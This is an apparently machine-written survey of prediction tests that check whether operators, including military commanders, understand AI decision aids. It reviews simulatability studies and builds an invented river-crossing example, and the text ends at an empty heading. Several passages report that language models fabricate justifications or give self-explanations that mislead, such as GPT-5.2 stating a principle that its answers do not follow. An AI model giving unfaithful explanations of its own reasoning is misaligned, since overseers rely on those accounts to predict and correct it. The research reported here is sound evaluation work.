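# Testing Whether Operators Understand an AI System by Asking Them to Predict Its Outputs

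## Testing understanding by asking for predictions

A prediction test measures how well a person understands an AI system. The person studies the system, then predicts its outputs for new inputs, and the tester compares the predictions with the real outputs. Psychologists in the 1980s asked questions of this kind about electric circuits. Computer scientists have since asked them about machine-learning models, mainly to learn whether an explanation of a model helps people. The same method could in principle test people who work with AI, including military commanders.

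Many of those people work with decision aids, which are software that gives a person assessments, forecasts or recommendations and leaves the decision to that person. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) describe an intelligence analyst whose software recommends activity in large data sets for further investigation. The analyst chooses what to report and what to pursue. Anyone who works with the aid's outputs is an operator. In an army, the staff presents alternative plans, called courses of action, to a commander, who is the operator with authority to decide.

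Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reports that commanders want AI decision aids for the operational level of war, where they must combine a lot of information quickly and lives depend on the result. The commander still formally makes the decision, but one who cannot tell what the aid tends to recommend, why, or when it goes wrong may be approving something he or she does not understand, which would make the approval mean little. CSET recommends formal examinations for operators involved in lethal operations, which raises the question of what those examinations should test.

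### Why looking inside, or asking, is not enough

Early AI systems mostly applied logical rules and could print the steps that led to a conclusion. Most current systems use machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs fit a body of examples. Nobody writes the rules, so the operator has no list of rules to read. Even a small system is hard to understand by inspecting its numbers. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) trained a neural network to guess from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Its two internal layers had 50 units each, with 2,500 connections between those layers alone, and a reader can learn almost nothing from the strength of any one connection. Large language models have billions of such numbers.

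A simpler type of model is not necessarily readable. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, pointed out that linear formulas, rule lists and decision trees all become opaque once they are big enough. A decision tree is a flow chart of questions. If every question has two answers and the tree is twelve questions deep, it can have 4,096 end points, but any single case passes through only twelve questions. An operator could therefore trace one case from top to bottom without understanding the whole tree.

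Operators usually get an explanation instead, meaning information about why the system produced an output. It may come from the system itself or from a separate method. One common method, LIME, probes the model with variations on a single input and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, which shows the operator which features counted for and against the output. The sum approximates the model near that input and may be inaccurate for inputs that differ more from it. Language models can write explanations in fluent prose, but CSET warns that they can also fabricate justifications. An operator may therefore read many explanations and still misunderstand the system.

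The easiest way to check whether operators understand a system is to ask them. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) designed a questionnaire with items such as whether an explanation seems complete and has enough detail. It measures the degree to which users *feel* that they understand. They treat the user's mental model, a person's internal picture of what a system does and why, as something to measure separately. This is partly because psychological studies have found that people overestimated how well they understood complex systems, and noticed the gaps when they had to explain how the systems worked.

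People also underestimate their own understanding. In *Mental Models*, Norman (1983) describes watching experienced users of pocket calculators solve arithmetic problems while thinking aloud. They pressed the clear button several times before each problem, even on machines that did not need clearing, and some wrote down partial results for fear of wiping the memory. Norman found that people often doubt their knowledge of a device even when it is complete and correct, so they would rate their understanding too low on a questionnaire.

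Hase and Bansal compared people's ratings of explanations with their ability to predict a system's outputs. Their participants, 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system had produced its output. They also predicted what the system would do when the input changed. For a model that classified film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of between a loss of 2.9 percentage points and a gain of 5.2. For the income model, the range was from a loss of 2.6 to a gain of 5.3. Both ranges include zero, but Hase and Bansal say they have not ruled out a real link. The students were rating explanations, not their own grasp of the model, so the evidence bears on self-report only indirectly. Still, anyone who wants to use ratings in place of a test would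 first have to show that the two agree.

### Where the idea came from

Prediction tests are based on the idea that if you understand a system, you can predict it, although philosophers dispute how far the reverse holds. The modern form of this idea comes from research on mental models. Norman wrote that a mental model's purpose is to let a person understand and anticipate a system's behaviour, so the model must have predictive power, meaning that people should be able to "run" it in their heads.

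Norman also introduced a notation that is useful for thinking about tests. In it, *t* is the system and *M(t)* is the user's mental model of it. Researchers can't observe *M(t)* directly, so they form a conception of it, *C(M(t))*, from what the user says and does. A test score is part of *C(M(t))*, so it can misrepresent the user's mental model, just as that model can misrepresent the system.

A study of how people think about electricity from the same period, described in Gentner's *Mental Models, Psychology of* (2002), shows how predictions can reveal a mental model. Some people picture electric current as water flowing through a pipe, with batteries as pumps and resistors as narrow stretches. Others picture a crowd moving through a hall, with resistors as gates. The water picture makes it easy to work out what two batteries will do together, because two pumps push harder than one. The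 crowd picture handles resistors well but has no natural place for a battery. Participants answered a questionnaire about how they thought of electricity, then made predictions about simple circuits. Those with the water picture did better on combinations of batteries, and those with the crowd picture on combinations of resistors.

So the pattern of right and wrong answers gave information that a total score would not have. The choice of problems mattered just as much, because an examiner who set only battery problems would have concluded that the water group understood electricity and the crowd group did not.

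Gentner also reports that as people grow familiar with a system, they stop working out what it will do and instead recall what it did before. A test that repeats familiar cases may therefore measure memory rather than understanding. The usual precaution is to use held-out cases, which the operator has not seen while learning about the system.

Wrong mental models can have serious consequences outside the laboratory. According to Gentner, operators early in the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant saw high pressure in the coolant, concluded that there was too much of it, and pumped coolant out. The level was actually dangerously low, and the pressure was rising because the water was turning to steam. The operators read the instrument correctly but misunderstood the state of the reactor that produced the reading.

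The idea entered machine learning as "simulatability". Lipton called a model simulatable if a person can take it in all at once. Given the input and the model's parameters, the person should be able to work through every calculation in reasonable time and arrive at the output. He admitted that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought the limits of human cognition bounded the ambiguity.

A year later Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned the idea into tasks for human subjects. They complained that researchers judged a model's interpretability largely on a "you'll know it when you see it" basis, and they wanted experiments instead. In their forward task, a person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output. In their counterfactual task, the person also sees the output and must say how the input would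 have to change to produce a different one. They presented both as simplified exercises that lay people could do, which makes them cheaper than experiments with doctors or other specialists at their real work.

Hase and Bansal later altered the counterfactual task so that participants saw an input the experimenters had already changed and predicted what the model would do with it. This was easier to run on a large scale because participants no longer had to invent a change. It also tested something different, since they did not have to search for a change that would flip the output. Hase and Bansal call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, whether or not the person can follow its calculations.

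Both senses of "simulatability" are still used. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses Lipton's and limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can inspect them whole. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the predictive sense and applies counterfactual tests to explanations of language models, whose outputs nobody could calculate by hand. The predictive sense is the useful one for operators, and it defines simulatability as the degree to which a person can correctly predict a system's outputs.

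The US military's research funding agency, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), took up the same idea. According to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), DARPA planned its explainable-AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. The programme aimed to help users understand AI systems, trust them appropriately and manage them effectively. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a set of programme slides, listed questions a user might want to ask a system, including "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" The slides also listed ways to measure whether explanations worked, and separated users' opinions of an explanation from tests of their understanding. Ratings of clarity and usefulness came under user satisfaction, while predicting what the system will do came under the user's mental model.

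DARPA wanted to know which systems and explanations worked. Gunning and Aha describe evaluations that compare users who receive explanations with users who receive partial ones or none. This comparison can show that an explanation raises average accuracy, but not that any particular user understands the system. Certification requires a judgment about one person, so the same test has to meet a higher standard.

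### An invented example: the river crossing

In an invented example, an AI aid advises a commander whose force has to cross a river. The aid uses reports on the water level, the approach roads and the enemy's positions to recommend crossing north, crossing south or waiting. A tester assembles 100 held-out cases, and the aid recommends crossing north in 60 of them, crossing south in 30 and waiting in 10. These figures don't measure how often its recommendations are right.

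In forward prediction, a person says what the system will output for a given input before seeing the output. For example, the commander reads that the water is low, both roads are open and the enemy is close to the southern crossing, and answers "cross north" before the recommendation appears.

Counterfactual prediction means saying what the system would output if a known input changed in a stated way. The commander now knows that the aid recommended north in that case. The tester asks what it would have recommended if a landslide had closed the northern road.

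Elicitation means getting a person to express a mental model in words, diagrams or answers that others can examine. Here the tester might ask the commander to describe how the aid weighs water, roads and enemy positions against one another. Hoffman and colleagues reasonably count prediction as a method of elicitation, since predictions also expose a mental model. The tester can mark a prediction right or wrong by running the aid, whereas somebody has to judge a description.

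With any of the three methods, the tester can ask about the aid's output (whether it will recommend north), its reasons (whether the open road or the enemy's position led to the recommendation), or its correctness (whether north is in fact the better place to cross). An operator can succeed on one and fail on the others. For example, the commander may expect the aid to recommend north because the water is low, and be right about the recommendation but wrong about the reason, which was the enemy's position. The recommendation may also be a bad one if the enemy has moved since the last report.

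Lipton gives a real medical example of the same gap between prediction and understanding. A model that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia gave lower risks to patients who also had asthma. Fewer of these patients had in fact died, because they had received more aggressive treatment. A doctor who had noticed the pattern could have predicted the model's output for the next asthmatic patient. But the doctor would need to know about the treatment to see the danger of using the model to decide who needs urgent care, because patients with asthma would then lose the treatment that had kept their risk low.

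Doshi-Velez and Kim specified that participants in a prediction test should give the model's output regardless of the true answer, so someone who correctly predicts a mistake earns full credit. The choice of cases matters because, if a model is usually right, a person who knows the subject well will usually agree with it and seem to understand it without having studied it. Hase and Bansal guarded against this in their forward tests by choosing cases so that the model was wrong in half of them.

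In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a 2020 study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Holland Michel asks that military AI systems do what people expect, and for intelligible reasons. A commander deciding whether to accept a recommendation also needs to know when the system is likely to be wrong. Lipton made the general point that it matters which cases a model gets right, as well as how many, because human supervision helps most where the model fails and a person would not. A commander who foresaw all 60 recommendations to cross north might still not know which would end badly.

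## Forward prediction: saying what the system will output

In a forward test, the tester collects cases and runs the system on all of them. The operator studies some of the cases with the system's outputs, then predicts the outputs for cases the tester held back. Next the operator gets explanations or training and predicts again, and the tester compares the two scores.

The second round shows whether the explanations or training helped. An examiner who only wants to know how well an officer can predict an aid's outputs needs just one round, held after training. Researchers have mostly used forward tests to judge explanations rather than people, so their designs focus on comparing the two rounds.

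### Hase and Bansal's experiment

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on their income network and on a second network that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The networks classified about 83% and 81% of new cases correctly, respectively. Each of the 32 undergraduates worked with one network and one kind of explanation, and ten came back for a second test with a different pairing. After dropping a few participants who had low screening scores or answered implausibly fast, Hase and Bansal had 39 tests and 2,166 predictions.

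One of the five explanations was LIME. Another, Anchor, looks for a condition that makes the output very likely, such as the word "bittersweet" in a film review. The prototype method shows a stored example that resembles the case, and the decision-boundary method alters the case a little at a time until the output flips. The fifth, a composite, combined the other four.

In the forward test, students first studied 16 cases, each with the correct answer and the network's output. They then predicted the network's output for 16 or 32 new cases, depending on how much time they had, without looking back at the first 16. Next, they studied the first 16 again, this time with explanations, and predicted the outputs for the new cases a second time.

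Hase and Bansal took four precautions that no earlier study had combined. One was to keep the explained cases separate from the test cases. LIME's explanations include an estimated probability for the output, so a student who could see one during the test could copy the answer. Three earlier studies had used the same cases for explanation and testing.

They also measured accuracy before giving any explanations. People can learn a lot just by watching what a model does, and without this first measurement they would have attributed that learning to the explanations.

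As a third precaution, Hase and Bansal chose equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so that a student who always gave the correct answer would match the network only half the time.

Finally, students had to answer every case. If people can skip cases they are unsure of, they answer only where the explanation applies, so an explanation that covers only a few situations looks better than it is.

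### What the explanations added

Before seeing any explanations, students correctly predicted the network's output in 69.7% of forward cases. Guessing would have given about 50%, so they could anticipate the networks to some extent from only 16 examples.

In the study's counterfactual test, students saw a case, its correct answer and the network's output, then predicted the output for an altered version of the case. Half of the alterations changed the output. Students were right 63.1% of the time without explanations, then answered again while looking at explanations of the original outputs.

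The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students received explanations. Hase and Bansal divided the same predictions in two ways, by type of test and by task, so each prediction counts once in the first two columns and once in the last two.

| Explanation | Forward | Counterfactual | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 69.71% | 63.13% | 62.67% | 70.74% |
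| LIME | +5.70 | +5.25 | +0.99 | +11.25 |
| Anchor | +0.86 | +5.66 | +1.71 | +5.01 |
| Prototype | −2.64 | +9.53 | +3.68 | +1.68 |
| Decision boundary | −0.92 | +2.48 | −1.93 | +5.27 |
| Composite | −2.07 | +7.36 | +3.80 | +0.33 |

Only two of these changes are statistically distinguishable from zero. LIME added 11.25 points on the income records when forward and counterfactual predictions were pooled, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20 points. The prototype method added 9.53 points in the counterfactual tests, with an interval from about 1 to 18. In the forward tests alone, no explanation had an effect distinguishable from zero, and LIME's interval ran from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15.

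Even the two positive results could be due to chance. The table contains 20 comparisons, and at the 5% threshold that Hase and Bansal used, an average of one would appear significant even if none of the explanations had any effect. Hase and Bansal themselves warn about the wide intervals, and say that some of the other methods may have helped by amounts too small for their experiment to detect.

The students' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to how much the explanations helped them. They rated the composite explanations among the best of the five, but their forward predictions were on average slightly worse after seeing them.

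Memory limits may have lowered the forward scores. Some students said they had trouble remembering what they had learned once they could no longer see the 16 study cases. In the counterfactual test, the explanation appeared beside the case, and Hase and Bansal suggest that this may be why the prototype method helped in that test but not in the forward test. A low forward score can therefore mean that the person never understood the system or understood it and then forgot.

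### Practice, prior knowledge and useless explanations

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, objected to two features of this design. Students saw the correct answers while studying, which served no purpose and could bias them. They also went through the same cases twice, always first without explanations and then with them, so any improvement might have come from practice.

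The second objection is sound, because Hase and Bansal had no group that studied the cases twice without explanations. But practice should have raised the scores for every method, and the forward scores barely moved. The objection matters more for the LIME and prototype results, which did show gains that practice might explain.

Colin and colleagues instead assigned different participants to each condition. They recruited 1,150 people online and used six methods that produce heatmaps for image classifiers. A heatmap is a coloured overlay marking the parts of an image that mattered to the classifier's output. Participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new ones, and did this three times. The heatmaps appeared only during study, but the study images stayed available during the test so that participants had less to remember.

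One group saw no heatmaps. Another saw heatmaps that marked visually striking parts of each picture but were unrelated to the classifier. This second group was included because any colourful overlay might make people pay closer attention, which could be mistaken for a benefit of the explanation. By the last round, people who saw the unrelated heatmaps did slightly worse than those who saw none in one task, much worse in another and slightly better in the third. Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the third task doesn't support this.

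The real heatmaps helped in two tasks. In the first, the classifier was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. After three rounds, people without heatmaps correctly predicted its output 62.9% of the time, and people with the best heatmaps did so 84.1% of the time. In the second task, which used leaves from two plant families, the figures were 78.6% without heatmaps and 86.3% with the best ones.

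The third task was meant to represent understanding a system's failures. Participants had to predict the outputs of a classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and that misclassified half of the images in the set. No heatmap method helped, which is a discouraging result for operators. Colin and colleagues think this is because a heatmap shows which part of an image the classifier relied on but not which features of that part mattered. Knowing that the husky classifier relied on the background is enough to understand it, but knowing that a classifier relied on a fox's ears doesn't tell anyone which ear shape leads to which answer. They also found that the methods helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which fits this explanation.

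People also bring expectations to a test before they have studied anything. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) therefore started earlier than Hase and Bansal, asking 200 lay people to judge incomes from ten personal records before showing them any output. After a learning phase, participants predicted what the model would say about the same records. Those who had chosen their own questions in a chat window did better than those who had read all the explanations in a fixed report. However, Mindlin and colleagues scored the first round against people's true incomes and the last against the model's outputs, so the difference between the two scores isn't a clean measure of learning.

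### How long a prediction takes

A commander may not have several minutes to work out what an aid will recommend, so the speed of a prediction matters as well as its accuracy. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured both. Participants advised imaginary aliens on food or medicine, so they could not rely on prior knowledge. The model was a short list of rules that stayed on the screen throughout. The longer report of the work, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), includes a rule of this kind: if it is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm, recommend dairy or vegetables.

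Participants could see the rules, so this tested simulatability in Lipton's sense, in which a person works through the model's steps. They didn't need to remember earlier cases or guess how the model operated. Lage and colleagues varied the list's length, how often it repeated terms, and how many new concepts it introduced (combinations of conditions that the reader had to treat as a unit). Extra concepts increased response time by up to about 20 seconds, extra length by up to about 10, and repetition by a few seconds at most.

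None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, and they think the difficulty made people slower rather than less accurate. In pilot studies, people under time pressure guessed rather than risk leaving a question unanswered. A strict time limit will therefore probably lead to more guesses, but an examiner who sets no limit may pass someone who is too slow to use the aid.

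The times come from a selected group. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mostly because the others had failed the practice questions. People who are worse at applying logical rules would probably need longer. Working through a neural network's steps is hardly practical. Some participants in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) needed more than 30 minutes to calculate a neural network's output by hand.

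### What has changed since

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how accurate an explanation has to be before it helps, a question earlier forward tests had left open. Nobody knows the perfect explanation for a real model, so they simulated a model instead. They drew wandering curves and hid a peak or a valley in each. The simulated AI put a curve in class A if it had the peak and class B if it had the valley. Other bumps of similar size made the peak or valley hard to find without the heatmap that marked it.

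The 200 participants made 20 practice predictions, learning the AI's answer after each, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. The heatmap stayed visible during the test, but it marked only the location, so it didn't reveal the answer. For some groups, Baer and colleagues shifted the heatmap so that it only partly covered the right location.

With fully correct heatmaps, participants averaged 69.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Average accuracy was 62.5% when the heatmap covered 85% of the right spot, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. The first drop, from 69.0% to 62.5%, may have been due to chance.

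Among the 51 participants with correct heatmaps, the average of 69.0% combined 23 people who scored 80% or more with 28 others, many of whom scored close to chance. When Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI used, only 12 of the 23 high scorers named it, though some of the others may have known it without being able to put it into words. Confidence was an even weaker guide to understanding, since 37% of the people with the least accurate heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

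Baer and colleagues built an AI that was always right and followed a single rule. Many systems now in use are language models, which write their own explanations and may answer the same question differently each time. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants made a series of choices and then predicted the average choices of a generative AI. They tended to project their own choices onto the AI. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth applied Hase and Bansal's before-and-after comparison to language models, using counterfactual questions, and found that the models' written explanations helped people predict the models' answers.

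Hong and Roth also gave the same task to language models acting as judges. Researchers increasingly use models in place of people because experiments with people are slow and expensive, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that the models can bypass the explanations they are supposed to use. Even if models are useful for comparing explanations, they can't take an examination in an officer's place, because the examination is meant to test the officer's own ability to predict the aid.

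### A forward test for the river-crossing aid

Suppose a panel of experienced planners has reviewed the 100 held-out cases for the invented river-crossing aid and judged ten of its recommendations to be bad. The tester builds the test from those ten and ten good ones. The officer first studies 16 other cases with the aid's recommendations and can refer to them during the test, as Colin and colleagues allowed. One of the 20 items might read as follows.

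> Water level: low at both crossings.
> Approach roads: both open. The southern road is narrow and will slow the column.
> Enemy: one company near the northern crossing, reported nine hours ago. None reported near the southern crossing.
>
> What will the aid recommend: cross north, cross south, or wait? Give the aid's answer, even if you would decide differently.

The aid recommends crossing south because it treats every enemy report as current, regardless of age, as two of the study cases show. The planners judged north the better choice because the company had probably moved on and the northern road was faster. An officer who reasons as the planners did, and assumes the aid does too, will incorrectly answer "north", but one who noticed how the aid handles old reports will answer "south".

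The tester should not show the aid's explanation with the item, because it could reveal the answer and because officers in the field would not see it until they saw the recommendation itself. To find out whether a training course works, the tester could send half of a group of officers on the course, give the other half the same amount of time with the study cases, and then test everyone on the same 20 items.

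Balancing the cases is harder here than it was for film reviews, which came with correct labels. Nobody knows how a crossing would have gone if the force never attempted it, so the tester has to rely on the planners' judgment, and planners can disagree. The test also takes more work to build when the aid is good, because bad recommendations are rare. If only one in 50 were bad, the tester would need about 500 reviewed cases to find ten.

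## Counterfactual prediction: saying what a changed input would do

In a counterfactual test, the operator already knows the system's output for one case and predicts what it would be if something in the case changed. The tester then runs the system on the changed case to check the prediction.

In one river-crossing case, the water is low, both roads are open, an enemy company is near the southern crossing, and the aid recommends crossing north. Suppose the northern road crosses a small bridge before it reaches the river. The tester asks what the aid would recommend if an air strike had destroyed that bridge. The aid would still recommend north, though most officers would expect it to stop doing so. It uses only the status line of a road report, and the engineer who reported the damage described it in a remark and left the status as "open".

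An officer could get every forward item right and still miss this. Status lines are usually accurate, so in nearly all of the 100 held-out cases an "open" road is passable. In those cases, an officer who thinks the aid checks whether vehicles can get through will give the same answers as one who knows that it uses only the status line. The two officers would give different answers about the destroyed bridge.

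If a tester put the destroyed bridge into a forward item instead and the officer got it wrong, the tester wouldn't know whether the officer had misjudged the effect of the bridge, the water or the enemy. In the counterfactual version, the officer already knows the output for the original case, so a wrong answer suggests the officer misjudged the effect of the bridge. Philosophers of explanation value "what if" questions for related reasons.

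An officer who knows the original output can also just repeat it as the prediction. Hase and Bansal limited this strategy by making half of their changes alter the output.

### Precision and generality

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) formally defined the counterfactual test to grade the explanations that language models write for their own answers. A person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and forms a mental model, *h*. For any new question *x′*, *h(x′)* is either the answer the person expects from the model or "cannot tell".

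Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can. A person will then expect it to answer "yes" when asked whether penguins can fly. If it does, the model is wrong about penguins, but its explanation helped the person predict its answer correctly. The explanation doesn't help the person predict whether the model would say pigs can use chopsticks, so the person answers "cannot tell".

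Let *S* be the set of new questions for which the person expects a particular answer. If *S* contains *n* questions and the model's real answer matches the person's expectation in *m* of them, then:

> simulation precision = *m* / *n*
>
> simulation generality = 1 − the average similarity between two questions in *S*

Precision measures how often the explanation leads to the right expectation, and generality measures the variety of questions it helps with. One of Chen and colleagues' three measures of similarity, the Jaccard index, is the number of words two questions share divided by the number of distinct words in both combined, ignoring common words such as "the".

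Suppose the river-crossing aid explains its recommendation like this: "The northern road is passable. If it were not, I would recommend waiting." The tester changes the case in five ways.

| Change | Officer expects | Aid recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Northern road flooded | Wait | Wait |
| Northern road mined | Wait | Wait |
| Northern bridge destroyed | Wait | North |
| Enemy company moves to the northern crossing | Cannot tell | South |
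| Enemy company withdraws | Cannot tell | North |

The officer makes three predictions and gets two right, so precision is about 0.67. "Northern road flooded" and "northern road mined" share two of their four distinct words, a similarity of 0.5. Each shares only "northern" with "northern bridge destroyed", one of five distinct words, for a similarity of 0.2. The average similarity across the three pairs is 0.3, so generality is 1 − 0.3, or 0.7.

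Counting words is a crude way to measure variety. A flooded road and a mined road both have the status "closed" in this aid, so asking about each one repeats the same question.

An examiner would have to adapt precision to test people, because it leaves out every "cannot tell" answer. An officer who predicted only the flooded road and answered "cannot tell" to the rest would have perfect precision. Precision is also a measure of the explanation rather than the reader. The officer in the table reasoned correctly from the aid's explanation and still got the bridge wrong. Chen and colleagues would count that error against the explanation, but an examiner using the same questions would count it against the officer.

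### The first results

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI language models that are now several generations old. In one task, the models answered yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning from general knowledge. Online workers who had passed a qualifying exam judged what answer each explanation implied. In the other task, the models chose the better of two replies to a post. People agreed with one another much less on this task, and GPT-4 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another, so Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of people to make the judgments.

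Even on the first task, people could disagree about what an explanation implied. One explanation compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans. Some readers thought they could infer from it how the model would answer a question about whether turtles outlive sharks, and others thought they couldn't. Chen and colleagues therefore asked people to judge only whether the explanation logically implied an answer, and let them fill gaps with common sense.

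When people could infer an answer to a yes-or-no question, they predicted GPT-3.5's answer correctly about 77% of the time and GPT-4's between 81% and 84% of the time. On the other task, GPT-4 made the predictions, and 85% to 93% of them were correct. Guessing would be right about half the time on both tasks. But people could infer an answer to only about 59% of the yes-or-no questions, so the explanations led to a correct prediction for slightly fewer than half of the questions written to test them.

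In one of the failures, GPT-4 answered that it would be hard to find a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly would not be hard to find.

People also rated how sensible each explanation seemed. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02), although the raters agreed moderately with one another (about 0.38). An explanation that seems sensible may therefore be no better at helping people predict what the model will do next.

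Chen and colleagues never asked anyone to predict the answers without an explanation. A person who knew only the original answer might have done nearly as well, so their figures don't show how much the explanations helped.

### When the output is a piece of writing

A decision aid may write a paragraph of assessment instead of choosing among three options, and nobody can predict a paragraph word for word. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore redefines the person's prediction as the set of all outputs that contain certain pieces of information. If a model explains that its news summaries include the key event and any important quotations, the reader can expect both in the next summary. Precision is then the share of these expected pieces that appear in the new output.

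Three students checked GPT-4 Turbo's news summaries, and three others checked its medical advice. In the summaries, 81% to 89% of the expected pieces appeared, depending on whether the model wrote its explanation before or after the summary. In the medical advice, only 51% to 59% did. Limpijankit and colleagues then ran a larger comparison of three models, using GPT-4 Turbo in place of the students, and again found higher precision for the summaries.

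Small details seem to change medical advice more than they change a summary. A model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly, but tell the same person to stop taking a caffeine supplement if the question mentions one. Military assessments probably resemble medical advice in this respect. The medical scores are less reliable than the summary scores, though, because GPT-4 Turbo also had to split each explanation into its pieces, and did so correctly for only 57% of the medical explanations, against 96% of the summary explanations.

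The students checked finished outputs for each piece and never made predictions, so the experiment measured whether the model kept to its explanations. An examiner who wanted predictions could mix the system's real output with fakes and ask the person to pick out the real one. Chen and colleagues proposed this method but did not test it.

### Explanations written by the system itself

Hong and Roth compared predictions made with and without the model's explanation, which Chen and colleagues had not done. In their January 2026 experiment, 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. They predicted first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence, on a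 scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

The volunteers became much more confident but hardly more accurate, which is worrying for anyone hoping to train commanders with explanations. Their written reasons show how an explanation could mislead them. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer concluded that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth classed the comparison as a persuasive detail that did not determine GPT-4's answer.

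AI judges benefited far more than the volunteers did. Across explanations from three models, a weaker judge gained about 31 percentage points on average and a stronger one about 15. The volunteers saw only GPT-4's explanations, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But on the questions that people also answered, the AI judge made the same yes-or-no prediction as the person only about 60% of the time. AI judges can take shortcuts that people don't, so a large gain for them is weak evidence that officers would benefit.

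The two largest recent studies used only AI judges. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, most of them descriptions of patients, employees or bank customers. Five models, four of them among the 18, predicted the answers. Explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model they were predicting, removing 11% to 37% of their errors.

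Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. These replacements removed about nine-tenths as many errors as the model's own explanations did. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) reports a similar result. When the AI judge read the step-by-step reasoning of one model, Llama 3, its score for predicting that model rose by 24 points. The same reasoning raised its score for predicting two other models by 18 points on average. The judges therefore gained mostly information about the subject matter, which any competent model could have supplied. An officer's score could rise for the same reason, without the officer learning anything specific to the aid.

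The June experiment also compared the models' own reasoning with feature attributions, which list the parts of the input that most influenced an answer. The judge, GPT-5-mini, had 1,204 pairs of questions about short passages of text. Step-by-step reasoning raised the share of answers the judge predicted exactly by 18 to 24 points, depending on the model. Naming the most influential sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points. Naming individual words made almost no difference, and having another model rewrite the attribution in smoother prose also helped little. Justifications that the models wrote after answering added only 3 to 4 points.

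Some explanations misled the predicting models. In between 6% and 15% of Mayne and colleagues' cases, all five models predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, although their count includes cases that the models might have got wrong without any explanation. In one case, a car could either continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of taking no action. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

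### Editing the input to change the output

In the counterfactual task that Doshi-Velez and Kim first proposed, the person looks for a change to the input that would produce a different output, instead of predicting the effect of a given change. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, tried a version of this task with 173 people and two models that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. The models were right almost 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for people, so participants could not rely on their own judgment of the reviews.

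For each review, participants guessed the model's classification and then had three minutes to edit the text so that the classification changed. The model's confidence updated on the screen as they typed. In the 20 training reviews, most groups also saw an explanation, usually as highlighted words. No group saw explanations in the ten test reviews. One test review followed every two training reviews so that participants had less to remember.

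None of the explanations made people significantly better at guessing the verdict, and every group scored between 53% and 61%. The groups did differ on the editing task. When the model was BERT, a neural network for processing text, people who had trained without explanations flipped its verdict on 12% of the test reviews, and people who had trained with LIME flipped 8%, a difference that could be chance. Arora and colleagues had also trained a much simpler model to copy BERT's verdicts, and used it to list the 20 words that counted most towards each verdict. People who had trained with these lists and with highlights from the simpler model flipped 32%.

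Arora and colleagues think people can learn a few of the words that influence a model without learning how everything in a review combines into a verdict. That is enough to push the verdict one way but not to predict it. Being able to push the verdict may not amount to much understanding, though. About one edit in five used a word from the lists, and the confidence display stayed on during the test, so people could also try edits until one worked.

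For the river-crossing aid, the tester might ask an officer for the smallest change that would make the aid recommend south. One good answer is a report that the enemy company has moved to the northern crossing. An officer who gives this answer knows that a single false or outdated report could send the force to the wrong place, and knows which report to check before accepting the recommendation. The officer should get one attempt, without the display.

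Arora and colleagues also restricted which edits participants could make. Participants could change "my husband and I" to "we", but they could not invent rude staff, because the review would then have described a different stay. The researchers threw out submissions that broke this rule.

### Choosing the changed cases

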